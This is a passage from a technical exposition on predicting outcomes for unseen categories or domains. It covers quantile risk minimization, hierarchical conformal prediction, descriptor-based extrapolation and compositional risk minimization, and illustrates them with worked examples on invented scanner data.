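Blanchard and colleagues also tried a compromise between one classifier per domain and a single classifier for the pooled data. On new domains without labels, it always did worse than the single pooled classifier. This fits the formula for partial pooling, in which data from other categories improve the estimates for known categories, but the estimate for a category with no labelled cases uses only what is common to all categories.

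### Between the average and the worst case

The theorem concerns the average loss over new domains, and a model with a low average loss can still do very badly on a few of them. Training for the worst possible domain can sacrifice accuracy everywhere else to guard against something very unlikely. If new domains come from a distribution, an engineer can instead ask for low error on most of them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea. The user chooses a probability *q*, and training minimizes the error level that the model will stay within on a new domain with probability *q*. When *q* is 1, this level is the worst-case error, ignoring domains of probability zero. When *q* is 0.5, it is the median error, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the average if the mean and median coincide for every model.

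The three criteria can favour three different models. Suppose ten brands are equally common and the error rates are as follows:

| Model | Error rates on the ten brands | Average | 0.9 quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% on seven, 20% on two, 40% on one | 9.4% | 20% | 40% |
| Second | 8% on nine, 50% on one | 12.2% | 8% | 50% |
| Third | 15% on all ten | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The first model is best on average, the second at the 0.9 quantile and the third in the worst case. The second model also shows a weakness of the quantile, which does not reflect how bad the results are for the remaining tenth of the brands.

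The engineer has only the model's errors on the known domains. Eastwood and colleagues smooth these errors into a continuous distribution whose tail extends beyond the largest one observed, then train the model to lower the chosen quantile of that distribution. They prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of domains and cases grow. With few domains, a higher *q* still makes the model more cautious, but *q* is no longer a reliable probability. With ten brands, for example, the 0.99 quantile depends heavily on the smoothing rule.

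Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on recognising 182 animal species in wildlife camera photographs, using 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. Ordinary training gave an average loss of 1.31 over the test cameras and a loss of 2.73 at the 90th percentile. Training with *q* = 0.9 reduced these to 0.98 and 1.81. The improvement in the average is odd, because the method is aimed at the harder cameras. They suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to be representative, or that the benchmark's test cameras are harder than its training cameras and so aren't draws from the same distribution. On a set of molecules with 44,930 training domains, the result was closer to the theory. With *q* = 0.99, the average loss barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.053, while the worst loss fell from 16.0 to 7.2.

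### Why a 90 per cent range needs nine categories

The 3.9 mm range in the scanner example relied on normal distributions. Conformal prediction builds ranges without assuming any particular distribution shape. The ordinary version requires all cases to be exchangeable, which fails here because two scans from the same brand tend to be more alike than scans from different brands. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) instead assumes hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that reordering the categories, or the cases within any category, leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

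Their method works in four steps:

1. Fit any model to some of the known categories.
2. On the remaining categories, the calibration set, record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. If there are *K* calibration categories, give each a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1), shared equally among its cases. Assign the last 1/(*K* + 1) to an infinite error, which stands in for the new category.
4. Find the smallest error *T* such that errors up to *T* carry at least 90 per cent of the weight. The range for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus *T*.

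Lee and colleagues prove that this range contains the outcome of a case from a new category with at least 90 per cent probability. If no two errors are equal, the probability is at most 90 per cent plus 2/(*K* + 1).

The finite errors have a total weight of *K*/(*K* + 1). For *T* to be finite, this must be at least 0.9, so *K* must be at least 9. This requirement follows from ranking the errors. If we draw one case at random from each calibration category and one from the new category, then by exchangeability each of these *K* + 1 cases is equally likely to have the largest error. The new one therefore exceeds all the others with probability 1/(*K* + 1). With eight calibration categories this probability is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Even a range as wide as the largest known error could then miss more than a tenth of the time, and the data don't limit how far beyond that error the new one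 might lie. With nine categories the probability is exactly 10 per cent.

The eight brands in the example are therefore one too few, even before the engineers set some aside to fit the model. The random-effects model still gave them a range because it assumes a normal distribution, which determines how quickly large effects become rare. A 95 per cent range needs at least 19 calibration categories, and a 99 per cent range needs at least 99. Some versions of the method need more. Dunn and colleagues treat ties more cautiously and need more than nine categories for a 90 per cent set, and their intervals that cut off each tail separately need 19.

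Dropping the infinite error makes the range finite for any number of categories, but weakens the guarantee. Dunn and colleagues proposed this variant and showed that it is correct in the limit of many categories. Lee and colleagues later worked out its guarantee for small numbers of categories. With eight calibration categories, a nominal 90 per cent range is guaranteed only 80 per cent coverage.

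Dunn and colleagues tested three methods on a sleep study of 18 commercial drivers, who were limited to three hours of sleep a night. They predicted a driver's reaction time from the number of short nights and the driver's normal reaction time, leaving out each driver in turn and aiming for 90 per cent coverage. The variant without the infinite error covered 87 per cent of the outcomes. Drawing one random case per driver, which turns the data into an ordinary exchangeable sample, covered 94 per cent. Averaging over 100 such draws covered 95 per cent and gave more stable results.

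A method can meet its coverage guarantee and still give ranges too wide to be of much use. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, used census data to predict the incomes of foreign-born full-time workers in California. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 areas as known categories and one as the new category. Lee and colleagues' method, set to 90 per cent, covered 98.3 per cent of the incomes, but its ranges were $531,277 wide on average. They were this wide partly because of the infinite error. With ten calibration categories, the method has to use the 99th percentile of the finite errors to guarantee 90 per cent. Mallick and colleagues' own method can also use labelled cases from the new area. With 20 of them, its ranges averaged $174,906 wide and covered 93.8 per cent of the incomes.

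These guarantees are again averages over new categories, so they would permit the 37 per cent coverage in the scanner example. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) aim for a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the ranges cover a chosen share of the cases *within* the new category. To cover 90 per cent of patients on 95 per cent of new brands, the engineers would have to widen their range from ±3.7 to ±5.2 mm. One of the paper's methods finds, for each calibration category, the error that 90 per cent of its cases stay within, and then applies the ranking argument to these values.

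Duchi and colleagues tried this on electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They trained on five electrodes with about 20,000 measurements each and tested on ten others. When they required success on more than about two thirds of new electrodes, the range covered the entire scale from 0 to 2,000, which made it uninformative. Five electrodes were too few, even with about 100,000 measurements in total. The ranking argument gives the same threshold if two electrodes are left for calibration, because a new electrode is worse than both with probability 1/3.

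One unusual category in the calibration set can also widen the ranges for all new ones. Duchi and colleagues reduce this problem by using a few labelled cases from the new category to rescale the errors. They show that a guarantee for each specific category, rather than for a randomly drawn one, is essentially impossible without further assumptions.

### When the new category is not a typical draw

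Exchangeability fails if the new category came to attention because it is unusual. Suppose the engineers have to make predictions for the ninth brand because it gives the thickest readings of the nine. The largest of nine normal effects is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 3 mm in the example, and the other eight then average slightly below it. The forecast will therefore be about 3.3 mm too low on average. The ranking argument also fails, because the new brand is certain to exceed the others instead of having a 1/9 chance of doing so. The known brands would look the same as before, so the engineers could discover the problem only by asking how the new brand was chosen.

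The method of Mallick and colleagues assumes that the number of cases in a known category is unrelated to how its outcomes are distributed. This would be false if, say, small hospitals treated sicker patients. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately for the Californian areas, where coverage nevertheless stayed above 90 per cent.

Categories that arrive over time are perhaps the most common exception. If scanners improve every year, the next brand will probably resemble recent ones more than old ones, but exchangeability gives all of them equal weight. In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) instead assume that each cohort, such as the asylum seekers who arrive in a given period, differs from the previous one by a random shift that has mean zero and does not predict the next shift.

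Bansak and colleagues want to predict a long-term outcome for the newest cohort, which has no outcomes yet. The previous cohort has only a short-term outcome, and the one before that has both. The standard approach is to fit a model to the oldest cohort alone. Bansak and colleagues instead use that cohort to estimate how the long-term outcome depends on the short-term one and the features. They then use this relationship to fill in the middle cohort's missing long-term outcomes, and fit the final model to those.

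In their theorem, each shift adds an error roughly equal to its strength multiplied by the variance that the predictors leave unexplained. Suppose both shifts have a strength of 0.05, and the unexplained variance is 1 with the features alone and 0.4 with the features and the short-term outcome. The standard approach then has a squared error of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and the combined approach 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The last shift adds 0.05 to both errors because no outcome from the newest cohort is available. The combined approach also had clearly lower errors on data about asylum seekers in the Netherlands and an early education programme in the United States.

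A steady trend would violate the assumption of no momentum unless the model includes time as a feature. Adding a feature also works for other known differences between categories. If brand D belongs to a newer generation of machines, the engineers can add generation to the model, and then only the remaining brand effects need to be exchangeable. This requires several known brands from the new generation, or an assumption about how the outcome changes from one generation to the next.

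## Using descriptions of categories and relations between them

A scanner's generation is a descriptor, a measured property of a category that is also known for new categories. If engineers know several descriptors of every brand, such as magnet strength and slice thickness, they can give the model these numbers instead of the brand's name. Brand D then becomes a new point in a space that already contains the known brands, just as Mars fell between the Moon and Earth when their names were replaced with their gravities.

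With one-hot codes, data from known brands can't determine the coefficient for a new brand. Brands A, B and C have the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a code for brand D needs a fourth number. That number is zero in every training scan, so its coefficient can take any value without changing the fit. Each further brand adds another number with the same problem. A list of descriptors stays the same length when a new brand is added, so data from the known brands may be enough to determine every coefficient.

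Descriptions of categories can still contain identity codes. Some recommender systems represent each product by a short sequence of tokens based on its content, and add an arbitrary token to distinguish products that would otherwise share a sequence. The model cannot predict the arbitrary token for a product that was absent from training. *Purely Semantic Indexing for LLM-based Generative Recommendation and Retrieval* (2025) proposes codes without such tokens, and these codes improved recommendations most clearly for products absent from training.

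Descriptors can come from a data sheet, a map or the cases themselves. The brain-imaging tool *Neurofind* uses measures of each scan's image quality. It trains a random forest to predict from these measures the corrections that a standard method makes for each scanner, and then uses the forest to predict corrections for unseen scans.

### Which new categories the known ones can reach

Suppose a scanner's average reading of heart-wall thickness depends linearly on each of three descriptors of its brand, and on nothing else about the brand. The invented readings below are for the same group of patients.

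| Brand | Magnet (tesla) | Slice thickness (mm) | Pixel width (mm) | Average reading (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 6 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| D (new) | 3.0 | 7 | 1.25 | ? |
| E (new) | 1.5 | 7 | 1.5 | ? |

Brand B differs from A only in its magnet, and its reading is 0.6 mm lower. Brand C has slices 2 mm thinner and pixels 0.5 mm narrower than A, and its reading is 1.0 mm lower. Brand D differs from A by the full change from A to B plus half the change from A to C, so its reading must be 10.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 8.9 mm.

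Brand E has thinner slices than A but equally wide pixels. In the known brands, A, B and C, thin slices always came with narrow pixels, so we can't tell from the data which of the two lowered the reading. If slice thickness was responsible, E's reading is 9.5 mm, and if pixel width was, it is 10.0 mm. Both explanations fit the known brands exactly, and both give 8.9 mm for D. If the two effects can also have opposite signs, E's reading could be anything. More scans from the same three brands would not help separate the effects, but scans from a fourth brand with a different pairing of slice thickness and pixel width would.

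In general, a linear model can predict for a new category if the difference between the new category's descriptors and those of a reference category is a weighted sum of the known categories' differences from that reference. With three descriptors, the engineers need at least four known brands to cover every possible new brand, and each extra descriptor requires at least one more. One-hot codes are the extreme case because each new category adds its own descriptor, so the model can never predict for it.

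A new category can meet the condition even if it is far from the known ones. A brand that differs from A only in having a 7-tesla magnet is also reachable, with a predicted reading of 7.8 mm. But that prediction relies on the straight line continuing far beyond 3 tesla.

### Linear effects on hidden variables

Few measurements respond to anything in a straight line. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, require linearity only in variables that nobody observes. Their main application is cells in which biologists have switched genes on or off. In their model, each case starts in a hidden state *Z*, the category shifts this state, and an unknown function *f* turns the result into measurements:

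measurements = *f*(*Z* + *Wa*)

Here *a* is the list of numbers that describes the category, and *W* is an unknown matrix that converts it into a shift. Write *a*₀ for the reference category. The span condition is that *a*(new) − *a*₀ is a weighted sum of the differences *a* − *a*₀ for the known categories. If it holds, the training data identify the whole distribution of measurements in the new category, under these assumptions:

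- The function *f* adds no noise and is smoothly invertible, so different hidden states always give different measurements.
- The hidden state has a normal distribution that each category moves without changing its shape, and its number of dimensions is known.
- The known categories shift the hidden state in enough different directions to cover all its dimensions.

The proof first shows that if two such models agree on every known category, their hidden spaces can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The same transformation applies to all the known shifts, and therefore to any weighted sum of them, so the two models must also agree on the new category.

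Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with untreated cells and three gene knockouts, in which the hidden state has two dimensions. Knocking out gene 1 shifts the hidden state by (1, 0), gene 2 by (0, 1) and gene 3 by (1, 1). The training data contain untreated cells and the knockouts of genes 1 and 2, all with one-hot codes. Gene 3's shift is the sum of the other two, but its code (0, 0, 1) is not a linear combination of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The training data therefore cover both dimensions of the hidden space but don't determine gene 3's shift.

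They then replace the codes with the descriptor lists (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2). (For real genes, such lists might come from pretrained models, which a later section examines.) The third list equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so the model must predict a shift of (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.2) for gene 3. If the true shift is still (1, 1), this prediction is unique but wrong, and no amount of data on genes 1 and 2 would reveal the mistake. The span condition guarantees a single answer only if the effects are linear in the descriptors.

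In one simulation, the method placed a new condition correctly in the hidden space, but the training data barely covered that region, and the predicted measurements did not fully match the true ones. The theorem avoids this problem because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so unlimited data would cover every region.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, generalise the span condition. They point out that if nothing links the categories, one can change the effect of an unseen category at will without affecting any known one. They link the categories through a fixed list of descriptors, on which the logarithms of probability ratios depend linearly. Suppose the hidden concept is whether a tissue is inflamed, and 20 per cent of samples are inflamed in one category and 50 per cent in another. The odds are then 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. If a new category's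 descriptors lie halfway between those of the two known categories, its log odds are also halfway between theirs. This gives odds of 1 to 2, or a rate of 33 per cent, whereas averaging the two rates would give 35 per cent.

Their theorem allows prediction for a new category if its descriptor list is a weighted average of the known lists, with weights that sum to one but can be negative. Brand D's list, for example, equals B's plus half of C's minus half of A's. This is the same condition as before, and Yi and colleagues recover the result for shifted normal distributions as a special case. Their descriptors can also include interactions between simpler attributes, which matter for the new combinations in the next section. The main restriction is that every hidden state possible in one category must be possible in all of them, including the new one. This excludes, for instance, an intervention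 that fixes a hidden variable at a single value.

### Unseen values of a numerical intervention

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study a related problem, where the new setting is an untried value of a numerical intervention such as a dose. Suppose a drug raises a hormone by 2 units per milligram, and a patient's outcome depends on the hormone along some unknown curve. A trial tested doses up to 1 milligram, and a doctor wants to know the average outcome at 2 milligrams. The outcomes plotted against dose don't determine this, as Saengkyongam and colleagues prove. But the larger dose only shifts each patient's hormone level by 4 units, and if natural levels vary widely, some patients in the trial already had levels that high. Their outcomes reveal the curve in that region. The average outcome at dose *a* is then

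average of *ℓ*(*Ma* + *V*) over all patients

where *ℓ* is the curve, *M* is the effect of the dose on the hormone, and *V* is each patient's natural level.

Patients with naturally high levels may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. The method therefore gives the model *V* as a separate input and assumes that the effects of *V* and the hormone add together. If nobody measured the hormone, a neural network can reconstruct it from other measurements, up to a change of scale and origin, as long as the dose affects the hormone linearly.

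The natural variation must be independent of the dose and able to reach every value. The tested doses must also fill a continuous range, so a finite list of categories, such as a handful of scanner brands, would not qualify even with numerical descriptors. The three sets of conditions compare as follows.

| | Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | Saengkyongam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
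| What must be linear | Shift of the hidden state | Log probability ratios | Effect of the intervention on the hidden state |
| Training categories | A finite list can suffice | A finite list can suffice | A continuous range of values |
| Hidden variation | Normal, same shape everywhere | Same support in every category | Covers every value |
| What becomes predictable | Measurements within the span | Measurements for weighted averages of known descriptor lists | Average outcome at any value |

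Saengkyongam and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. They trained it on intervention values between −1 and 1 and tested it on values between −3 and −1, with up to ten interventions at once. Its errors were far smaller than those of a neural network that predicted the outcome directly from the intervention, and about as small as those of a version given the true hidden variables.

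### Neighbours instead of coordinates

It can be easier to say which categories are alike than to describe each one in numbers. An adjacency graph records this by joining each pair of neighbouring categories with a line. Lucena (2020) gave an early demonstration with *StructureBoost*, a boosting program that takes such a graph as an input. When one of its trees divides the categories into two groups, each group must be connected, meaning that a path within the group links any two of its members. On a map of the United States, a tree may separate New England from the other states, but it may not separate New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania from the others, because that would cut New England off from the rest of its group. A category without training data must therefore be grouped with at least one of its neighbours.

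The 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia allow more than four million such divisions. Lucena's program samples a few at random, for example by drawing a tree of lines that connects all the states and cutting one line at a time.

Lucena used weather records from California to predict whether it would rain on a given day, based only on the county and the month. He removed three of the 58 counties, Riverside, Mariposa and Trinity, from the training and validation data and tested only on those. He compared StructureBoost with CatBoost and LightGBM, which received the county as an ordinary category. StructureBoost had lower errors at every training set size (*p* < 0.01). With 2,500 training cases, its monthly probabilities of rain were close to the true ones in all three counties. CatBoost and LightGBM each gave the same predictions for all three, because their defaults do not distinguish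 between unseen categories. Their probabilities were too high for Riverside, which is dry, and too low for Trinity.

The test suits the method, because rainfall changes gradually across a map and only three counties were missing. Lucena also did not give the rival programs the counties' latitude and longitude, which might have closed much of the gap.

A similarity kernel assigns a number to every pair of categories, so it can express degrees of likeness. The simplest way to use one is to take a weighted average. If brands A, B and C have disease rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and brand D's similarities to them are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, then D's predicted rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. With one-hot codes, every pair of different brands has similarity zero, so the weighted average becomes 0/0.

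Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, apply this idea to neural networks. Their network has a separate output for each known category, and for a new category it averages these outputs, weighted by similarity. The theory assumes that the rules for two categories differ by at most a constant times the distance between their descriptors. This resembles the earlier limits on a curve's slope, and it allows curved relationships that the span condition would not. If the method averages over all known categories within a distance *B*, its extra error is at most of the order of

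*B* + √(*c*/(*n* × *N* × *B*^*r*))

where *N* is the number of known categories, *n* is the smallest number of cases in any of them, *r* is the number of descriptors, and *c* depends on how flexible the network is. A small *B* keeps the neighbours similar but leaves fewer of them. If each descriptor runs from 0 to 1 and *B* is 0.1, roughly a fifth of the known categories are close enough with one descriptor, but only about 0.4 per cent with three. A thousand known categories would then provide about four neighbours. If there are none, the rule in the theorem sets the output to zero, which is as arbitrary as the software defaults described earlier. In an artificial test with 15 categories, the method did well on most of the new ones but failed on those without a near neighbour in training.

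Yao and colleagues gave the descriptors to all the rival methods as ordinary inputs, so their comparison is fairer than Lucena's. One task was to predict temperatures in US states, with geographical location as the descriptor. When trained on 24 northern states and tested on 24 southern ones, their method had a mean squared error of 0.342, compared with 0.445 for ordinary training. With training on eastern states and testing on western ones, the errors were 0.236 and 0.328.

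The choice of similarity measure also affects accuracy. In a test on satellite images from Asian countries, averaging all the outputs equally gave an accuracy of 26.9 per cent in the worst region. Geographical weights raised it to 27.4 per cent, and a mixture of geographical and learned weights raised it to 28.1 per cent. Learned weights alone reduced it to 21.2 per cent. In the mixture, the learned weights helped to correct some similarities based on distance. Turkey is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but its architecture has more European influence, and the mixture gave it a lower similarity to them than distance alone would suggest.

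### Descriptions in words

Many labels describe their category. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) deals with text variables such as cargo and destination, which have up to 466 values. One-hot coding treats "soybeans" and "soybean meal" as unrelated, but a language model can turn each label into 384 numbers that reflect its meaning. There are often fewer categories than that, so the known categories cannot determine a coefficient for every number. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, compresses such output to 30 numbers per column.

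Some systems combine text embeddings with an older encoding. *TILE* (2026) passes each suitable text column to the predictive model both as a language-model embedding and as a target encoding. All unseen categories get the same target encoding, so the model can distinguish between them only by their embeddings.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, measured how much a written description helps on held-out categories. They used the PACS images described earlier, holding out one of the four styles at a time. A language model encoded a short phrase describing the style, such as "a pencil sketch", and a linear classifier received this encoding along with features of the image. Adding the description raised average accuracy on the unseen style from 91.7 to 93.3 per cent with a small DINOv3 image model and from 95.4 to 96.2 per cent with a large one.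 With a large CLIP model, accuracy stayed at 98.6 per cent.

These gains are small, and the span condition suggests that they are weak evidence about how useful the descriptions are. Three training styles give only three points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the fourth style is very unlikely to lie in the plane through them. Zhu and colleagues explain the results differently. They argue that a picture of a dog has the label "dog" in any style, so one rule based on the image works for all styles, and a description can help only a classifier too limited to learn that rule.

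A description matters more when the right answer depends on the category. Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring the description raises the error rate by at least *γε*/2, where *γ* is the smallest gap in probability between the best answer and the next best, and *ε* is the probability that two descriptions drawn at random have different best answers. If *γ* is 0.8 and *ε* is 0.5, the error rate rises by at least 20 percentage points.

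To test this, they predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, with each reviewer as a category. The training data came from 1,252 reviewers and the test data from 1,334 others. Each reviewer's description consisted of 20 of their other reviews, without the ratings. Using these descriptions raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.4 per cent, about as much as accuracy varied between runs of the model without them.

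In another test, the model predicted how a particular person would judge the sentiment of a sentence. Adding the person's age, region of upbringing and other details raised accuracy from 49.1 to 90.5 per cent. However, Zhu and colleagues split the training and test data by the source of the sentences, so the same people may have judged sentences in both. If so, a detailed profile can partly serve to identify someone whose judgements were in the training data, which makes this result weak evidence of how well the model would predict the judgements of new people.

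*ItemRAG* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for product recommendations made by a language model. The researchers removed certain products, and every record of anyone buying them, from the training data and from the database that the model retrieves from. Performance on these products was only about 1 per cent lower on average than in the ordinary test. The comparison excluded the rival systems that learn from past purchases, because they cannot handle unseen products. But the language model's own training may have included text about some of the products, in which case they were new only to the recommender's records.

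### Properties that no descriptor records

The main weakness of all these methods is that two categories can have the same descriptors and different outcomes. Suppose brands F and G have the same magnet, slice thickness and pixel width. F's manufacturer sells to screening clinics, where 10% of patients have the disease, and G's sells to specialist hospitals, where 90% do. Nobody recorded the type of customer. A model that receives only the three descriptors must give both brands the same prediction. If only F was in the training data, the model will learn a rate of 10% and predict it for G too. Because G's descriptors are identical to F's, G passes the span condition and has the closest possible neighbour, so the error can't be detected from the descriptors.

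Training on both brands doesn't solve the problem. If they are equally common and the model must say whether each patient has the disease, any single answer for both brands is wrong half the time. A model that knew the brand would answer "no" for F and "yes" for G and be wrong a tenth of the time. Zhu and colleagues also prove bounds on this loss, the increase in error rate from using the descriptors instead of the brand. The lower bound is the average difference in probability between the best answer given the brand and the next best, counted as zero wherever the descriptors lead to the same best answer. The upper bound is the probability that the descriptors lead to a different answer. Here the difference is 0.8 and the probability of a different answer is 0.5, so the bounds are 0.4 and 0.5. The actual loss is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

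Recording more properties reduces the risk, but it also increases the number of known categories needed to cover the space. The properties may also be unavailable for older data. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that engineers often have these records only for the system they are working on now, because their older data sets were collected before anyone kept such records.

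If there are clearly more known categories than descriptors, engineers can estimate the typical error of predictions based on the descriptors. They add the descriptors to the random-effects model and treat the unexplained part of each brand's effect as a draw from a common population. In the earlier wall-thickness example with unlimited known brands, descriptors that explained three quarters of the variance between brands would reduce the standard deviation of the unexplained brand effects from 2 mm to 1 mm. The standard deviation of the forecast for a patient on a new brand would fall from 2.24 mm to 1.41 mm. With only brands A, B and C and their three descriptors, the linear rule fits every average exactly, so engineers have no residuals from which to estimate this error.

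## New combinations of attribute values already seen

A category can combine the values of several attributes. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, each picture shows a landbird or a waterbird against a background of land or water, which makes four combinations. If no training picture shows a waterbird on land but later pictures do, that is a compositional shift, like the large spots on brand C machines in the first section.

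*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model can handle such a shift by recombining what it has learned about each attribute. The paper treats both the outcome and the context variable as attributes that together produce the features. It assumes that each combination of attribute values produces the same distribution of features in training and in use, and that every value of each attribute occurs in training.

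### Adding energies

Suppose that brand A machines have scanned both healthy and diseased people, but brand B machines have scanned only healthy volunteers. A hospital now wants to use brand B for patients. Write (0, 0) for a healthy person on brand A, (1, 0) for a diseased person on brand A, (0, 1) for a healthy person on brand B, and (1, 1) for the combination missing from training. The additive energy assumption is

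log P(*x* | *y*, *a*) = −*E*₁(*x*, *y*) − *E*₂(*x*, *a*) − log *Z*(*y*, *a*)

where *x* stands for the features, *y* for the disease and *a* for the brand. Each *E* is an energy, which is low when the features fit that attribute value well. *Z* is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it does not depend on *x*.

Under this assumption, an image is probable if it fits both the bird and the background. Unlike some earlier theories, this assumption doesn't require the pixels to be a sum of a bird image and a background image. Mahajan and colleagues point out that shape, size and colour rarely add up this way at a single pixel.

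The total energy of the missing combination follows from the other three:

*E*₁(*x*, 1) + *E*₂(*x*, 1) = [*E*₁(*x*, 1) + *E*₂(*x*, 0)] + [*E*₁(*x*, 0) + *E*₂(*x*, 1)] − [*E*₁(*x*, 0) + *E*₂(*x*, 0)]

In terms of energies, (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). The training data determine each term on the right up to a constant that is the same for every *x*, which the normalising constant absorbs. Adding energies means multiplying probabilities, so P(*x* | 1, 1) is proportional to P(*x* | 1, 0) × P(*x* | 0, 1) / P(*x* | 0, 0). The following calculation uses invented scans whose only feature is whether they are bright or dull.

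| Combination | Bright | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): healthy, brand A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0): diseased, brand A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1): healthy, brand B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1), before normalising | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 2 | 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| (1, 1), divided by the total of 2.125 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Adding and subtracting the probabilities themselves would have given an impossible probability of 1.1 for a bright scan. If half of brand B's patients have the disease, a patient with a bright scan has it with probability 0.94/(0.94 + 0.5), or 0.65, and a patient with a dull scan has it with probability 0.11. An ordinary classifier with the brand as an input would predict a probability of zero for both, because every brand B scan in its training data came from a healthy person.

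### Which combinations are within reach

The general rule uses one-hot codes with a column for each attribute value. With the columns healthy, diseased, brand A and brand B, the calculation above becomes

(0, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0)

The discrete affine hull of the training combinations is the set of combinations whose code is a weighted sum of the training codes, with weights that add up to one and can be negative. This is the span condition of the previous section, applied to the attribute codes. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if a model with additive energies matches the feature distribution of every training combination, it also matches the distribution of every combination in the hull.

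A new value of a single attribute is never in the hull. As with the one-hot codes in the previous section, brand C needs its own column. That column is zero in every training code, so it is also zero in every weighted sum of them. The data therefore do not determine its energy *E*₂(*x*, C).

A combination of familiar values can lie outside the hull if two attributes always change together, as slice thickness and pixel width did in the previous section. For example, if the training data include only healthy people scanned on brand A and diseased people scanned on brand B, they do not determine what scans of healthy people on brand B would look like.

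With two attributes, the hull is easy to draw on a grid with a row for each value of one attribute and a column for each value of the other. Whenever three corners of a rectangle are in the hull, so is the fourth. Starting from the training combinations and repeatedly filling in fourth corners gives the whole hull. If the training combinations form separate blocks that share no row or column, this process never fills a cell that pairs a row from one block with a column from another.

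Mahajan and colleagues call their limit sharp because additive energies determine every combination inside the hull but do not, by themselves, determine those outside it. To prove the claim about combinations outside the hull, they take one block, add an arbitrary function of *x* to the energies of its rows and subtract the same function from those of its columns. The totals within the block stay the same, so the model still fits all the training data, but the total for a row of this block and a column of another one changes. A stronger assumption about the energies could still allow the model to predict combinations outside the hull.

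### How many combinations are enough

For two attributes with *d* values each, 2*d* − 1 well-chosen combinations cover the whole grid. With ten brands and ten diseases, one complete row and one complete column are enough, which is 19 of the 100 combinations. With *m* attributes, the minimum is *m*(*d* − 1) + 1, because each training combination after the first adds at most one dimension to the hull. For ten attributes with ten values each, 91 of the ten billion combinations could be enough.

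Engineers can rarely choose the combinations so carefully. If the combinations are drawn at random, about 2*cd*(*m* + 1 + ln *d*) draws cover everything with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*c*. For a probability of 90 per cent, the ten attributes need about 2,660 draws. The grid of ten brands and ten diseases needs about 1,060 draws, although it has only 100 combinations, so the guarantee is useful mainly when there are many attributes. In simulations with two attributes of 10 to 50 values each, training on a fifth of the combinations gave accuracy within about 10 percentage points of that from training on all of them.

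More data on the same combinations does not enlarge the hull. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a matching result from experiments in which vision models got better at unseen combinations when the training data contained more varied combinations, but not when it only contained more images. The paper also proves that two combinations per value are enough if a model represents each image as a sum of one part per concept. For the discrete affine hull, the arrangement of the combinations also matters. Two separate two-by-two blocks contain two combinations for every value, but their hull does not include any combination that mixes values from the two blocks.

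### The training procedure

Estimating the full distribution of images is very hard, mainly because of the normalising constant. Compositional risk minimization (CRM) avoids this by training a classifier instead:

1. Count how often each combination occurs in the training data.
2. Train a neural network that computes one energy for each attribute value. The score of a combination is minus the sum of its energies, plus the logarithm of its training share, minus a bias. The network learns a separate bias for each observed combination, in place of log *Z*, while it learns to predict the whole combination from the features.
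3. Calculate new biases for all combinations, including unseen ones.
4. To make a prediction, replace the training shares with the expected shares in the new population, or with equal shares if these are unknown. Then add up the probabilities of all combinations that have the same outcome.

In step 3, the new bias of a combination *z* is

*B*\*(*z*) = log of the average, over training cases, of exp(−*E*(*x*, *z*)) / *D*(*x*)

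where *E*(*x*, *z*) is the combination's total energy and *D*(*x*) is the probability of the features in the training data as a whole, which the classifier from step 2 supplies up to a constant. Dividing by *D*(*x*) cancels the frequency with which each *x* occurs in training, so the average is a sum over all possible *x*, which is exactly the normalising constant. In the scanner example, if the three observed combinations are equally common, half of the training scans are bright. The average is then 0.5 × 2/0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125/0.5 = 2.125, the same total as in the table.

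This is a form of importance weighting, so the training data must cover every feature value that the new combination can produce. The theory assumes that every combination can produce every possible *x*. With real images, the average may depend on a few training images that resemble images of the missing combination.

### Tests with one combination held out

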